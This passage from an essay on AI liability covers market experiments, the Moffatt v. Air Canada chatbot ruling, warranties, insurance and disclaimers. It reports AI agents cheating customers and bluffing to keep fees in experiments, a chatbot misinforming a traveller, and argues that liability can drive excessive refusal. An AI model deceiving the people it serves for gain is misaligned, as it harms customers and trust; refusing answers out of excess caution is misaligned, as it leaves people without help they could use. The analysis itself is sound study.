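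Disclosing the AI's objective also helped. In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. Many chose to maximise the total gain for both sides instead of their own profit. When customers could see this choice, they favoured those experts, and the markets did very well even without liability. The advantage disappeared when the choice was hidden. But the disclosed objective was the AI's real one. A company's statement that its chatbot puts users first would have the same effect only if users had good reason to believe it.

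Erlei and Meub later repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1 on both sides. One-off markets again mostly failed without liability, except when the experts' objective was to maximise the total gain. In markets that ran for 16 rounds, most customers started to buy as prices fell, but experts without that objective kept cheating them.

Neither study had courts, lawyers or disputed facts. Liability meant only that an expert could not leave a problem unsolved. Real liability should work best for answers like the traveller's, where a border officer's stamp eventually shows who was right. It will help the woman with the bad knee much less, because she may never be able to prove that she didn't need the operation.

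### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows what a claim can recover. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary price. The airline then refused the reduction because another page on its website ruled out applications after travel.

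The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found that Air Canada had negligently misinformed a customer through its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also noted that the chatbot's reply had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

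He had kept a screenshot, and the rule and the price difference were easy to establish, but he still waited about 15 months for a decision. Many people would drop a claim for that amount, so a company could expect to pay for only a fraction of its chatbot's mistakes.

The ruling is also a weak guide to what would happen if a general chatbot had misled him. Air Canada was answering a customer's questions about its own fares, and the customer then paid it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its answers could be wrong, and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A defamation case doesn't settle who pays for bad advice, but this one suggests that general warnings may protect a company better than Air Canada's link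 did.

### Warranties and insurance

A company can also promise in advance to pay for losses caused by its wrong answers. If 2% of a travel company's visa answers are wrong and each error costs a customer $1,200, a full warranty would cost the company an average of $24 per booking. At an error rate of 10%, it would cost $120. A cheap warranty therefore signals that the company is confident in its answers, because offering one would be expensive for a company that is often wrong. Such a warranty would weaken the incentive to bluff in Arghal and colleagues' game, where the agent kept its fee even when it failed.

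With full cover, the traveller no longer has a reason to spend $20 on a check. If she had to bear the first $200 of any loss, checking would be worth the $20 whenever she was less than 90% sure of the answer, so she would still look up the doubtful ones. The warranty should also require her to give her passport and stopovers correctly.

Ordinary chatbot users have had nothing like this. In 2025, OpenAI's American consumer terms offered no warranty of accuracy and capped the company's liability at the larger of $100 or a year's payments. Even if the traveller paid $20 a month and could recover the full $240, her action threshold for the trip would fall only from 75% to about 71%. The promises large AI companies made to business customers from 2023 mostly covered copyright claims, not wrong answers.

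In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began insuring companies that deploy AI, through Lloyd's of London, against losses caused by tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it wouldn't necessarily cover the errors that everyone expected at 95%. An insurer also has a reason to test the chatbot before setting a price, which gives the company an outside check. Other insurers have become more cautious. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

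### Harms that money can't undo

A payment can replace a lost fare, but not a healthy organ or a missed funeral. Compensation should therefore reduce L in the action threshold only by the part of the loss it would repair. If a botched operation costs a patient $50,000 in wages and leaves her in permanent pain, a promise to cover the wages leaves most of L in place. The New Mexico lawyer's fine and Deloitte's refund had the same limitation.

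The threat of liability can still prevent such harms if the company expects that victims will prove their case and has enough money to pay them. A small developer facing a claim for ten million dollars may go bankrupt. For drug doses and surgery, it makes more sense to require a pharmacist or doctor to check beforehand and keep liability as a second protection.

### Disclaimers and refusals

Liability may also lead companies to attach a warning to every answer. That hasn't happened in medicine, where disclaimers had nearly disappeared from chatbots' answers by 2025, but companies may have felt little legal pressure until then. The law can make blanket warnings less useful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and bars companies from using contract terms to avoid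 liability under it. But it covers only injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so the traveller couldn't use it to recover her fare.

Excessive refusal seems a greater danger than excessive warnings. Suppose a traveller gains $400 if a visa answer is right and loses $1,200 if it is wrong. If she couldn't check the answer, she would want to act on it when she was at least 75% sure. A company that earns $1 from the answer and must cover her loss should answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure. Full liability makes the company far more cautious than she is because it bears her whole loss but gets none of her gain.

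It could avoid this by offering answers with and without a guarantee. At 90% confidence, it could tell the traveller that she probably doesn't need a visa, or charge her at least $120 to guarantee that answer. The price of the guarantee would give her a good reason to spend $20 on a check instead, which would be the better choice.
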